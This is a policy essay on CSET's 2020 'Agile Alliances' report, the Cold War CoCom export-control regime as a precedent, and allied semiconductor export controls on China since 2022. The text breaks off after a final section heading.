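# CSET's "Agile Alliances" (2020) and Cold War export controls as a precedent for allied AI policy

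## What the report proposed and how it chose its partners

Export controls are government rules that prohibit selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a licence to do so. They mostly cover dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. The chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems are a prominent example today. One country's controls do little if buyers can get the same technology from another country, so governments have long tried to agree on what to restrict. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc.

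In February 2020, *Agile Alliances* proposed that the United States and its allies act together on AI by restricting China's access to the technology, pooling research and data, and setting common standards. Andrew Imbrie, Ryan Fedasiuk, Catherine Aiken, Tarun Chhabra and Husanjot Chahal wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation founded at Georgetown University in January 2019. They called their goal a "democratic way of AI", meaning that AI is developed and used in line with privacy, civil liberties and accountable government. They never mentioned CoCom. Other writers compared the report's proposals to it, and that comparison depends in part on what the report proposed and how well it supported those proposals.

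American alliances were under strain when *Agile Alliances* was published. Governments were quarrelling over who should pay for common defence, and the United States had withdrawn from some international agreements. *Agile Alliances* cites an estimate that more than 100 countries were buying surveillance and censorship equipment from China and Russia, taking training in it or copying the methods. A month later, *Forging an Alliance Innovation Base* (2020), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, similarly called for a community of allied technology development and protection. Scott and Pan (2026), in *Allies and partners*, also want cross-border AI coalitions, though they describe decades-old alliances as "fraying".

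### The case for allies, and the ten initiatives

No single country holds all the talent, data and chip production that AI needs. Researchers live all over the world and move between countries, many governments hold useful datasets, and chip production spans several countries. Having many willing allies lets a country draw on resources it would otherwise have to build or buy. Imbrie and colleagues calculate that the United States and its allies account for nearly two-thirds of the world's spending on research and development. They leave the contrast with China and Russia mostly implicit, but CSET's *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* says that the two countries "often act alone".

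"Agile Alliances" also argues that alliances supply things the market does not. Firms already have reason to trade data or data-labelling services, but they have less reason to invest in AI safety and security or to agree on how to test systems before deployment, and governments can step in together here. These arguments make a good case for having allies, but they do not show that those allies will agree to act, which is harder to establish for any policy that costs them sales.

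The ten initiatives fall into three groups. The three under "defend" are the only ones about keeping technology from others. The allies would stop the transfer of sensitive technical information, coordinate their screening of foreign investment, and exploit hardware chokepoints, which are stages of a supply chain held by so few firms or countries that they can cut others off. Under "network", they would share non-sensitive government datasets, invest in machine learning that preserves privacy, make their military software and systems work together, run a joint research challenge, and train and exchange AI specialists. Under "project", they would shape global norms and standards for AI and help developing countries build digital infrastructure.

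Imbrie and colleagues concede that the programme has drawbacks, which they frame as three trade-offs. The first is between capability and dependency. Working through allies gives the United States capabilities it lacks, but it requires compromise, inefficiency and reliance on others. Countries can also turn networks of mutual dependence into weapons. Their example is SWIFT, the messaging system for payments between banks. The United States used it to strengthen sanctions on Iran, and China has been exploring alternatives. The same could happen with chips, since a country that loses a supplier has a strong reason to develop its own.

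The second trade-off is between competition and cooperation. The United States competes with its own allies for AI talent and industry, and it needs to work with China and Russia on accidents, crisis management and strategic stability. The third is between safety and speed. Governments that see AI as a source of national power may rush untested systems into use. To slow that down, "Agile Alliances" recommends shared testing standards and talks among American, Chinese and European technical experts. The report therefore favors denying China some technology while still working with it on safety, which is possible but may not be easy.

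### How the authors ranked countries

To enter the pool, a country needed a defence treaty, strategic partnership or defence cooperation agreement with the United States, and a national AI strategy that it had published or announced. The pool listed 38 countries and jurisdictions, including the United States, China and Hong Kong for comparison, which left 35 candidates. Candidates did not have to be democracies, and the pool included Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, though none of them made a final list.

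*Agile Alliances* uses 84 metrics, selected or created for the report, to measure what a country can contribute (capability) and how well its interests and values fit those of the United States (compatibility). It applies between 5 and 15 metrics to each initiative, with weights that vary by initiative, and names the six countries with the highest average composite scores as "optimal partners". The report prints the raw figures for those six so that readers can judge for themselves. It omits the weights and composite scores, so readers cannot tell how close the seventh country came to being chosen. A later memo by Imbrie and Fedasiuk, *Collaborating with allies to shape the trajectory of artificial intelligence*, gives the number of metrics as 34 and does not explain the difference.

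"Agile" in the title means a different group of countries for each task, and the lists vary accordingly. Japan and the United Kingdom appear on nine of the ten lists, while Taiwan and Israel appear only on the list for chips.

To stop technology transfer, Imbrie and colleagues want counterintelligence and police agencies to collect data on it together, standardise visa screening and agree on how to assess suspicious transactions. They also suggest "AI economic zones", modelled on Europe's Schengen Area, in which researchers from countries that accept common rules on espionage could move freely. Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, France and Australia score highest as partners, partly because they produce a lot of AI research and partly because they look exposed to technology transfer. One measure of exposure is the number of Chinese students, which ranges from 24,788 in France to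 128,498 in Australia. "Agile Alliances" calls such measures crude and says that few Chinese students willingly take part in industrial espionage. The student figures also include undergraduates, although an endnote says that almost no prominent case of technology transfer has involved them.

For investment screening, "Agile Alliances" proposes six partners for the United States: the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands, France, Italy and Japan. The aim is to develop a shared understanding of the risks in joint ventures and partial ownership, and common criteria for deciding which deals threaten national security. Chinese technology investment in these countries between 2016 and 2019 ranged from $6.28 billion in the United Kingdom to $0.81 billion in Japan. The report's proxy for a country's ability and will to screen investment is membership of four export control regimes: the Nuclear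 Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological weapons) and the Wassenaar Arrangement (for conventional arms and dual-use goods). All six countries belong to all four, so the measure does not distinguish between them. The report includes Japan even though its one survey respondent expressed no interest in coordinating investment screening with the United States.

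The only direct evidence in *Agile Alliances* of what allied governments wanted is a survey of their officials. In October and November 2019, CSET emailed 60 officials in 27 countries and the EU, mostly from foreign ministries, embassies and science agencies. Fifteen replied, from 11 countries and the EU. The sample was not random, and some of the names came through referrals. Two officials replied from each of Australia, Colombia and France, and one from each of the other countries and the EU. CSET also contacted four officials in Canada and four in India, but none of them replied.

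Twelve of the 15 respondents (80 percent) said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. The other three, who represented the EU, Germany and France, still valued the partnership but said that recent exchanges had been less fruitful. Their doubts matter more than the overall figure because Germany is an optimal partner for eight of the ten initiatives and France for six. Respondents rated their own governments' commitment to responsible AI at 7.9 out of ten on average, the United States' at 7.3 and China's at 3.8. The obstacles they named to working with the United States were industrial competition, trade disputes, weak American privacy protection and the American desire to "win" against China.

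Imbrie and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that the survey shows "a high degree of alignment" on AI interests and priorities. They received 15 replies, which they admit is a modest number, so each reply moves a percentage by almost seven points, and a single embassy official cannot commit a government. The later memo also overstates the survey's coverage, describing "more than a dozen" allies and partners when the replies came from exactly twelve. The survey is better read as a set of short interviews, useful for the complaints it turned up.

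### Hardware chokepoints

Initiative 3 comes closest to the work of a body like CoCom. It rests on a short paper by Saif Khan, also of CSET, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019), which starts from how firms make AI chips. These chips run many calculations in parallel and, as CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security* explains, can train a more powerful AI program at a small fraction of what ordinary processors would cost. Making one takes basic research, design software, chip design, chipmaking machines, materials, a factory (fab), and then packaging and distribution. Different countries specialise in different stages, and no country, including the United States and China, can make a leading AI chip entirely at home.

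Equipment is the most concentrated stage. By Khan's figures, three countries hold more than 90 percent of the market and six companies hold 78 percent. Lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns on silicon with light, has even fewer suppliers. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which cost more than $100 million each and make the most advanced chips. Only ASML and Nikon of Japan supply the next most advanced kind, a type of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine.

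Chipmakers label each generation of their technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. In 2019 the best Chinese fabs could manufacture at 14 nanometres, using imported machines. If the Netherlands and Japan withheld their advanced lithography machines, and the United States and Japan withheld other advanced tools, Khan expected Chinese production to fall back eventually to 90 nanometres at best. Leading AI chips need 16 nanometres or smaller. He thought China very unlikely to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade, mainly because it lacked people with the practical know-how, which nobody can get from blueprints or from taking a machine apart. He said he did not know how long a concerted effort to acquire that know-how would take.

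The proposed equipment controls were meant to keep China buying chips, since a country that cannot make advanced chips has to import them, and the exporters can then set terms. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* argues that controlling chips before equipment would push the target country to invest in its own fabs, eroding the exporters' advantage. Following the same logic, *Agile Alliances* proposes working with the Netherlands and Japan on lithography and with Japan on other machines, then agreeing with Taiwan and South Korea on the terms for selling leading-edge chips to China. Later American controls restricted both chips and equipment (CSIS 2025).

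Khan warned that the controls would reduce equipment makers' revenue, at least in the short run. The companies might also move operations to countries without controls, as happened after the United States restricted satellite exports, and China might retaliate. He left a full weighing of these effects to a future paper. Two months later, Imbrie and colleagues recommended the controls without mentioning any of these risks in their discussion of Initiative 3.

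The omission matters because the report's own data, shown below, suggest how much the partners had to lose. The capacity column covers logic chips, the kind that process data, and counts transistors rather than wafers to give advanced fabs their due weight.

| Optimal partner | Chip exports | Share to China | Share to the United States | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | $170 billion | 47.8% | 2.3% | 69.1% |
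| South Korea | $104 billion | 51.5% | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| Japan | $26.5 billion | 37.0% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| Israel | $2.19 billion | 66.0% | 17.0% | 7.1% |
| Singapore | $115 billion | 17.0% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Netherlands | $5.27 billion | 3.1% | 0.63% | 0% |

Imbrie and colleagues included the trade shares because they expected a country that sells a large part of its chips to the United States to be more willing to impose controls. By that test, the prospects for controls were poor. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Israel sent between 37 and 66 percent of their chip exports to China and between 1.7 and 17 percent to the United States. All six countries sold more to China than to the United States, from about four times as much for Israel to thirty times for South Korea. Taiwan's shares amount to roughly $81 billion in exports to China and $4 billion to the United States. "Agile Alliances" does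 not comment on this.

The Dutch row, by contrast, makes the Netherlands look as if it has almost nothing at stake in China, because it counts finished chips but not the machines that make them. Dutch chip exports to China come to about $160 million, less than the price of two EUV machines. Khan's figures give a better idea of the exposure. China supplied 15 percent of ASML's revenue, 18 percent of Tokyo Electron's and 28 percent of Nikon's. Applied Materials, an American company, had the highest share among the big equipment makers, at 30 percent. These are shares of each company's total revenue, not only of its equipment sales. The United States would therefore be asking allied firms to give up business that its own firms also depended on, which might make the request fairer but would not reduce the allied firms' losses.

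The survey also did not show that the partners were willing. Only two of the six, Japan and South Korea, answered, with one official each. Officials contacted in Israel, Singapore and the Netherlands, whose government's consent mattered most, did not reply, and the survey did not include Taiwan. One question asked whether the respondent's country was considering tighter rules on trade in chipmaking equipment. According to an endnote, about half of the 15 respondents were not sure, five thought it unlikely, and two, from Italy and South Korea, thought it somewhat likely.

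### The forums

Imbrie and colleagues name five existing forums for chip controls: the Wassenaar Arrangement, the World Semiconductor Council, the trade association SEMI, the Group of Seven, and a dialogue among the United States, South Korea and Japan. They do not propose a new organisation.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is the looser successor to CoCom. Its members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods, keep national controls on everything listed, and tell one another about certain sales and refusals. Each government decides alone whether to license an export. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, the arrangement "is not directed against any state or group of states", which makes it an odd choice for a policy aimed at China. Khan notes that the Wassenaar list already covered lithography machines for chips of 45 nanometres and below, but that governments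 often granted the licences. He proposed a new regime under which they would refuse most or all licence applications for China.

Wassenaar's membership is also a problem. Its 42 participating countries include Russia, one of the two powers the programme is meant to counter, but not Taiwan, Israel or Singapore, which make up half of the optimal partners for chips. An appendix to *Agile Alliances* says Wassenaar decides by consensus and that no single country has veto power, which is confusing at best. No member can veto another member's exports, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out, but any member can block a change to the control lists, and Russia has done so.

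Russia's obstruction of Wassenaar became serious. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a survey of 2025 by the Stockholm peace research institute, records that a Russian veto stopped several additions to the lists and that a growing number of governments adopted the controls on their own. In September 2025 the European Commission added technologies that Russia had blocked to the EU's own list, including chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The EU added more chipmaking tools a year later, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Wassenaar is still useful for drafting technical definitions. But Russia's membership was publicly known in 2020, and *Agile Alliances* could have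 warned that Russia might block the controls it proposed.

The World Semiconductor Council is a stranger choice because China's chip industry association belongs to it, along with those of the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Chinese association has been a full member since June 2006 (UPI, 2006), and the appendix itself lists China among the participants. Nanxiang Chen of the Chinese chipmaker Yangtze Memory Technologies chaired the council's May 2025 meeting in Qingdao (World Semiconductor Council, 2025), and the Chinese delegation attended the June 2026 meeting in Geneva (World Semiconductor Council, 2026). Governments might use such a body to learn what controls would cost the industry, but they could hardly use it to plan how to keep equipment from one of its members.

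SEMI is also an industry association, and its members include the firms that would lose sales. Russia and China do not belong to the Group of Seven or the three-way dialogue, but neither does the Dutch government. The plan depended on agreement between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, yet Wassenaar was the only one of the five forums where each of the three governments had its own seat, and Russia had one there too.

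## CoCom as a precedent: the case for and against

The United States and its allies set up CoCom soon after the Soviet Union acquired nuclear weapons. The governments that supplied advanced technology met without their rival and agreed on what to withhold from it. None of the five forums named in "Agile Alliances" could fill this role. The members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to 17. Supporters and opponents of a similar body for chips both cite CoCom's record.

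### How CoCom worked

No treaty bound CoCom's members. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, call it an informal "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Members also kept most of its work secret (Casey 2023, *Export Controls—International Coordination*, Congressional Research Service), which made it easier for a government to take part without being criticised at home.

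Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate common lists of banned technology, which included computers, software, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment. Each government then applied the lists under its own law. A Norwegian company that wanted to sell a listed machine tool to a Soviet factory had to apply to Norway's trade ministry. The ministry could refuse or ask the other members for an exception, arguing that the machine no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to have a military use. Every member had to consent, so on paper a single objection could stop the sale. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, by contrast, each government decides for itself whether to allow an export.

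CoCom had no power to punish a member that broke the rules. Each government policed its own companies, and some were much stricter than others. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that only the United States controlled re-exports, meaning the resale of its goods from one foreign country to another.

Congress gave the United States a way to put pressure on its partners with the Battle Act of 1951, which threatened to end all military, economic and financial aid to any country that allowed controlled exports to the Soviet bloc. Casey notes that CoCom was also part of a wider American strategy that offered allies foreign aid and freer trade. Because allies faced both threats and rewards, their early cooperation cannot be credited to CoCom alone.

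A related body called ChinCom controlled exports to China. Its controls were stricter than those on the Soviet Union because ChinCom was an embargo meant to punish China for its part in the Korean War, whereas CoCom was meant for a long competition with another superpower. Galeev and Sastry report that Chinese policy discussions of today's chip controls tend to refer to ChinCom. That may affect how China interprets any proposal to revive CoCom, even one that its supporters describe as narrow.

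After the Soviet Union collapsed, the members no longer had a common target, and they dissolved CoCom in 1994.

### The case for a successor

Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of the American export control agency, compared unilateral export controls to "damming half the river". Coordination makes controls more effective and keeps the cost from falling on one country's exporters. Casey finds both arguments in decades of American legislation.

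A looser arrangement could provide some of the benefits of a standing body, so the argument for a standing body is mainly about timing and consistency. CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once, whereas the United States now negotiates with one government at a time, and buyers can use the delay. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* cites a 2023 deal in which the Netherlands and Japan agreed to align their controls on deep ultraviolet lithography machines with American ones. The Netherlands did not extend its licensing to the older models until September 2024, and Chinese firms stockpiled them in the meantime. Lind and Mastanduno, who oppose a new CoCom, describe the same problem.

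Just Security proposes a "CoCom 2.0" made up of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. It would begin with chipmaking equipment and later cover the rest of the chip supply chain. American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers would face the same restrictions, so none would lose business to the others because its government was stricter. Common rules would also give the United States less reason to use its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. In April 2026 China gave itself the power to bar companies operating there from complying with foreign rules of this kind, so a Dutch company would be safer following Dutch law than American law.

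The membership suits the task better than Wassenaar's because it includes the main equipment makers and excludes Russia. But besides restricting advanced chips, the Just Security article calls for slowing China's production of the ordinary chips used in cars and refrigerators, partly to keep China from dominating that market. The trade in ordinary chips is much larger, and its military purpose is harder to establish. Allies that would accept a ban on the best machines might not accept one aimed at ordinary chips.

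The nearest thing to a legislative basis is the STRIDE Act (U.S. Congress, *Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement Act*, 2025), which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in November 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 44 to 0 in April 2026, the latest action listed in Legilist's *STRIDE Act*. As introduced, the bill would require the Secretary of State to work with chip-producing countries towards common controls on equipment, design tools, materials and servicing. It would also require joint monitoring and enforcement, and a report to Congress every 90 days.

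Just Security calls the STRIDE bill a viable path to a new CoCom, but the bill as introduced does not create a committee, a common list or a procedure for exceptions. American officials alone would judge whether other countries' measures were consistent with American policy, whereas CoCom members had a formal say in one another's exceptions. If a country fell short, the Secretary of State would ask an export advisory board to meet and agree on a plan of action within 21 days. The Secretary would also recommend how to apply the foreign direct product rule to that country's chip technology, and which of its companies and research institutions to add to the Entity List, the American list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods.

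Just Security presents STRIDE as the carrot and a companion bill, the MATCH Act, as the stick. STRIDE also contains penalties, although MATCH is certainly harsher. It would give allies 240 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers before the United States imposed its own rules on their equipment exports. The Dutch government objects that this infringes its sovereignty, and five other EU countries backed it at a ministers' meeting on 30 November 2026, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua that relays Politico. The Battle Act is the precedent for this kind of pressure, but it threatened to withdraw American aid, whereas the MATCH Act would regulate the allies' own sales.

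The case for CoCom as a precedent also depends on CoCom having succeeded. Galeev and Sastry write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", which is about as strong an endorsement as the literature offers, but their essay gives little evidence for it. They call enforcement CoCom's Achilles heel and describe its results as mixed even under nearly ideal conditions. They argue more carefully that whatever CoCom achieved came from cooperation among several supplier countries. They conclude that new controls would need multilateral enforcement and a way to track goods after they leave the factory. CoCom could not track goods this way, which let smugglers route them through other countries and falsify the paperwork on who would use them.

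### The case against

Lind and Mastanduno conclude from CoCom that control lists grow, targets get the technology anyway, and disputes over enforcement damage alliances. They think all three lessons apply more strongly to China.

Export control lists grow partly because civilian and military technology are hard to separate. In 1976 a Pentagon task force led by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued that the United States should concentrate on controlling the know-how to make advanced products. This was sensible, but the same know-how often serves both civilian and military production. The task force even favoured controls on commercial computers, because it thought their wide use would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. The Defense Department then drew up a list covering fifteen broad areas of technology, and the United States pressed CoCom to adopt wider controls.

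Foreign policy and domestic politics both helped expand export controls. American presidents used export restrictions to punish the Soviet Union for prosecuting a dissident and for invading Afghanistan, sometimes restricting goods that CoCom allowed. When trucks from a Soviet plant with Western equipment turned up in Afghanistan, members of Congress were outraged, and officials became more reluctant to approve sales. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Lind and Mastanduno argue that such expansion weakens a regime, because officials have more licences to process and allies have more trade to lose.

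CoCom's early lists included typewriters, as Galeev and Sastry point out, but by the 1960s the members had settled on a narrower embargo, which Lind and Mastanduno themselves say worked reasonably well. Much of the later pressure to expand the embargo came from the United States, and its partners resisted turning CoCom into a political instrument. One reason to want a committee that needs unanimous agreement is that it can restrain its most eager member. Lind and Mastanduno fear that a formal regime today would instead encourage the United States to pursue wider foreign policy goals through it, but their own account of CoCom does not clearly support that.

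The evidence that the Soviet Union acquired Western technology is much stronger. The KGB, its main intelligence service, set up a special directorate for the purpose in 1963 and had about a thousand agents working on it by the early 1980s. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. That figure is a share of what the Soviet Union acquired, so it doesn't show how much more it wanted and failed to get. The Soviet Union was also presumably having trouble buying the technology if it had to steal most of it.

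The members also allowed many restricted exports themselves, granting thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s, when relations with the Soviet Union improved. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance. The United States requested more exceptions, and other members followed. The number of exceptions shows that members had become somewhat less willing to enforce the embargo, but it doesn't measure how much military technology got through, because many exceptions may have covered goods that no longer mattered.

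The best-known CoCom violation involved Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg. In the early 1980s they supplied computer-controlled milling equipment that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. Norway's trade ministry recorded the equipment as spare parts for a civilian facility, and Japan's recorded it as older models that CoCom did not restrict. The companies kept updating the software at Soviet sites until 1984. American analysts noticed the new propellers only in 1987, and the United States then imposed trade sanctions on the companies.

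Toshiba had earlier turned the Soviet buyers down. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment, so one member's laxity made a company in another readier to break the rules. The case also shows how much damage a single sale can do when national officials accept what an exporter writes on a form. It is less useful for judging how often this happened. Galeev and Sastry consider it unusual because most violators sent their goods through a third country and most other evasions drew no strong American response.

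The worst dispute between allies was over a gas pipeline. Western European governments were helping the Soviet Union build it when Poland's communist government declared martial law in 1981. The United States responded with sanctions and applied them to European companies using American technology. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, complained of being "deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their firms to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts. Lind and Mastanduno report that the sanctions hardly affected the Soviet Union.

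This episode is good evidence against imposing controls on allies, but weaker evidence against CoCom. The dispute began when the United States went beyond what the members had agreed, and CoCom survived it by more than a decade. Supporters of a successor could fairly say that joint decisions are a way to avoid such disputes, but they would also have to explain why the bills they want Congress to pass rely on the same kind of threat.

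Lind and Mastanduno reject a new CoCom mainly because it would force countries to choose sides. Some governments hesitated to do that even in 1949, when the Soviet threat was more obvious and trade with the Soviet Union mattered less. South Korea, for example, might decline to join, and the United States would then have to punish an ally or accept a gap in the controls. They argue most directly against "CoCom's daughter", a proposal by the export control specialists Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein that would also use controls against human rights abuses and to protect supply chains. A body of six governments dealing only with chipmaking equipment would avoid some of these objections, but it would still require South Korea to choose sides.

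### Did the embargo slow the Soviet Union?

CoCom did not stop the Soviet Union from remaining a dangerous military rival for four decades, but a fairer test is whether it helped the West stay ahead. The economist Philip Hanson, whose 1981 book Lind and Mastanduno treat as the authoritative study, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. This is an informed judgement, but Hanson did not measure the effect.

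Maurice Mountain estimated in 1978 that export controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. He had directed the Defense Department's export control work, so he was assessing his own programme. His estimate also does not show how much of the lead would have existed without controls.

Using documents from a KGB defector, the Defense Department later estimated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The department wanted tighter controls, and the figure helped its case. It is also hard to reconcile with Mountain's estimate of two to five years in 1978, when the lead would have been about nine years if it shrank at a steady rate. The two estimates may have covered different technologies or measured the lead differently, so it would be unwise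 to combine them.

Opponents of controls can cite the later estimate to show that CoCom leaked badly. Supporters can cite it too, because if leaks shortened the American lead by about six years, preventing them would have been very valuable. Taken literally, the estimate also means that Soviet microelectronics covered about 16 years of American progress in ten, which suggests that the Soviet Union could make use of foreign technology.

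Yet this inability is central to Lind and Mastanduno's explanation of the Soviet lag. Factory managers risked missing their production quotas if they installed new technology. Copying Western products also kept Soviet industry behind, since the West had moved on by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a plant. Hanson found that imports of Western chemical equipment left the industry dependent on further imports. Managers at one plant made the British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and making three counterclockwise turns.

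Soviet organisations also hindered one another by seeking the same equipment. According to Galeev and Sastry, a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all be trying to get the same IBM computer. Ministries asked several intelligence agencies for identical machines. Lind and Mastanduno concede that the military sector, which had first claim on money and scientists, innovated reasonably well. This may explain how the lead in microelectronics could narrow while the wider Soviet economy fell further behind.

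CoCom's own effect is very hard to isolate. The embargo and the planned economy operated over the same decades, and either would have left Soviet technology behind. We also can't observe how the Soviet Union would have done if it had been able to buy Western technology freely. The chemical industry is a rough substitute for that comparison, and it suggests that access alone would not have closed the gap. The 1970s offer another partial test, because the American lead shrank after exceptions multiplied, but the KGB was also collecting technology on a large scale in those years. CoCom probably gave the West some extra time in military electronics, though nobody has shown how much.

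### The two open questions

Allies may not keep to common controls when the target is a major customer. CoCom members quarrelled and cheated even though trade with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, was never more than 10 percent of their total trade and most of them faced a Soviet military threat close to home. China is a far more important customer for the countries that would have to join a new body, and the Netherlands and Germany face no direct military threat from it. Lind and Mastanduno therefore expect cooperation to be harder to sustain. According to Just Security, a narrow focus, equal treatment of firms and the threat of American penalties could sustain it. CoCom's history makes the doubts reasonable, but its members never had to give up a market as large as China's.

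Another question is whether denial slows a country that can absorb foreign technology and develop its own. Lind and Mastanduno argue that Chinese firms do both far better than Soviet ones did, and that scarcity may push them to innovate. If so, each machine that evades the controls is more useful to China than it was to the Soviet Union. But a country that uses machines well also loses more when it cannot get them, especially if replacing them takes many years. The Soviet case doesn't show which effect is larger, because the Soviet Union made poor use of much of what it obtained.

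## Chip controls since 2022: allied agreement and effect on China

On 7 October 2022 the United States began restricting China's access to chip technology without waiting for the Netherlands, Japan or other countries to agree. An American official told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Some allies later joined with narrower rules, so the four years since provide some evidence on both questions that CoCom left open.

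### The American rules

CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* describes several kinds of control that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined in 2022. BIS banned sales of high-end AI chips to anyone operating in China. It required a licence for otherwise uncontrolled goods if a Chinese factory would use them to make advanced chips, including logic chips of 16 nanometres or smaller. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to support such production, even when all the goods involved were foreign.

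Tarun Chhabra, who co-wrote *Agile Alliances*, was then senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. Saif Khan, who had also contributed to CSET's earlier work, was a director in the same field there. Their positions are not evidence that the report led to the rules, which went against its advice by restricting the best chips as well as chipmaking equipment.

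Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, kept supplying Chinese customers with slightly slower chips that stayed within the limits. BIS decided that these chips provided "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in October 2023 it extended the controls to many more chips and machines. On 2 December 2024 it added 140 companies to the Entity List and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. It also widened the foreign direct product rule to cover foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American chip. BIS counted every chip made with American machines as American, which, by CSIS's reading, covers effectively all chips. It exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which by then had their own controls.

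American policy became less predictable in 2025. In April the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the export limits. Three months later, during trade talks with China, it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule allowing case-by-case review of licences for the H200 and similar chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

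Under Initiative 3, Taiwan and South Korea would have helped set the terms for such sales, but the United States set them alone. Tan (2026), in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, objects that manufacturing an H200 requires ASML's EUV machines, which the Netherlands had agreed to keep out of China at considerable cost. The Dutch had already given up sales of these machines to China when the United States sold it chips made with them.

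In December 2026 BIS still considers H200 licences case by case, but it has not opened the Chinese market to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Licences have not guaranteed sales. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them.

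Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this (BIS, 2026). Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The rule also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS cited the risk that chips sent to these countries would end up in China. *Agile Alliances* had listed Singapore among its six best partners for chip controls.

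Congress may soon turn parts of this policy into law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that efforts were under way to add three export control measures to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last senator whose approval the plan needed gave it on 3 December. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their equipment controls, down from 240 in an earlier version. The STRIDE Act is not in the package.

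### Compared with Initiative 3 and CoCom

| | Initiative 3's advice | CoCom | Controls since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | China | Soviet bloc | China in the American rules; no named country in the Dutch and Japanese rules |
| Members | United States, Netherlands and Japan for equipment; Taiwan and South Korea for chip sales | 17 by 1989: the United States, most NATO allies, Japan and Australia | No formal membership; the United States, the Netherlands and Japan run parallel controls |
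| Decision rule | Talks in existing forums, then national decisions | Common lists; every member had to consent to an exception | Each government decides alone |
| Timing | Equipment first, then terms for selling chips | Decisions applied to all members at once | United States in 2022, the other two from 2023, with later gaps |
| Legal force abroad | National law | National law; only the United States controlled re-exports | American rules reach many foreign-made goods; allied rules do not |
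| Trade with the target | Partners sent 3 to 66 percent of their chip exports to China | At most 10 percent of members' total trade | China is the largest trading partner of several suppliers, including Japan and South Korea |

The trade figures measure different things, but they all suggest that today's allies have more to lose than CoCom's members did. The decision rule matters as much. CoCom required unanimity, which gave allies some control over American sales, but no ally had a vote on sales of the H20 or the H200.

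### What the allies agreed to

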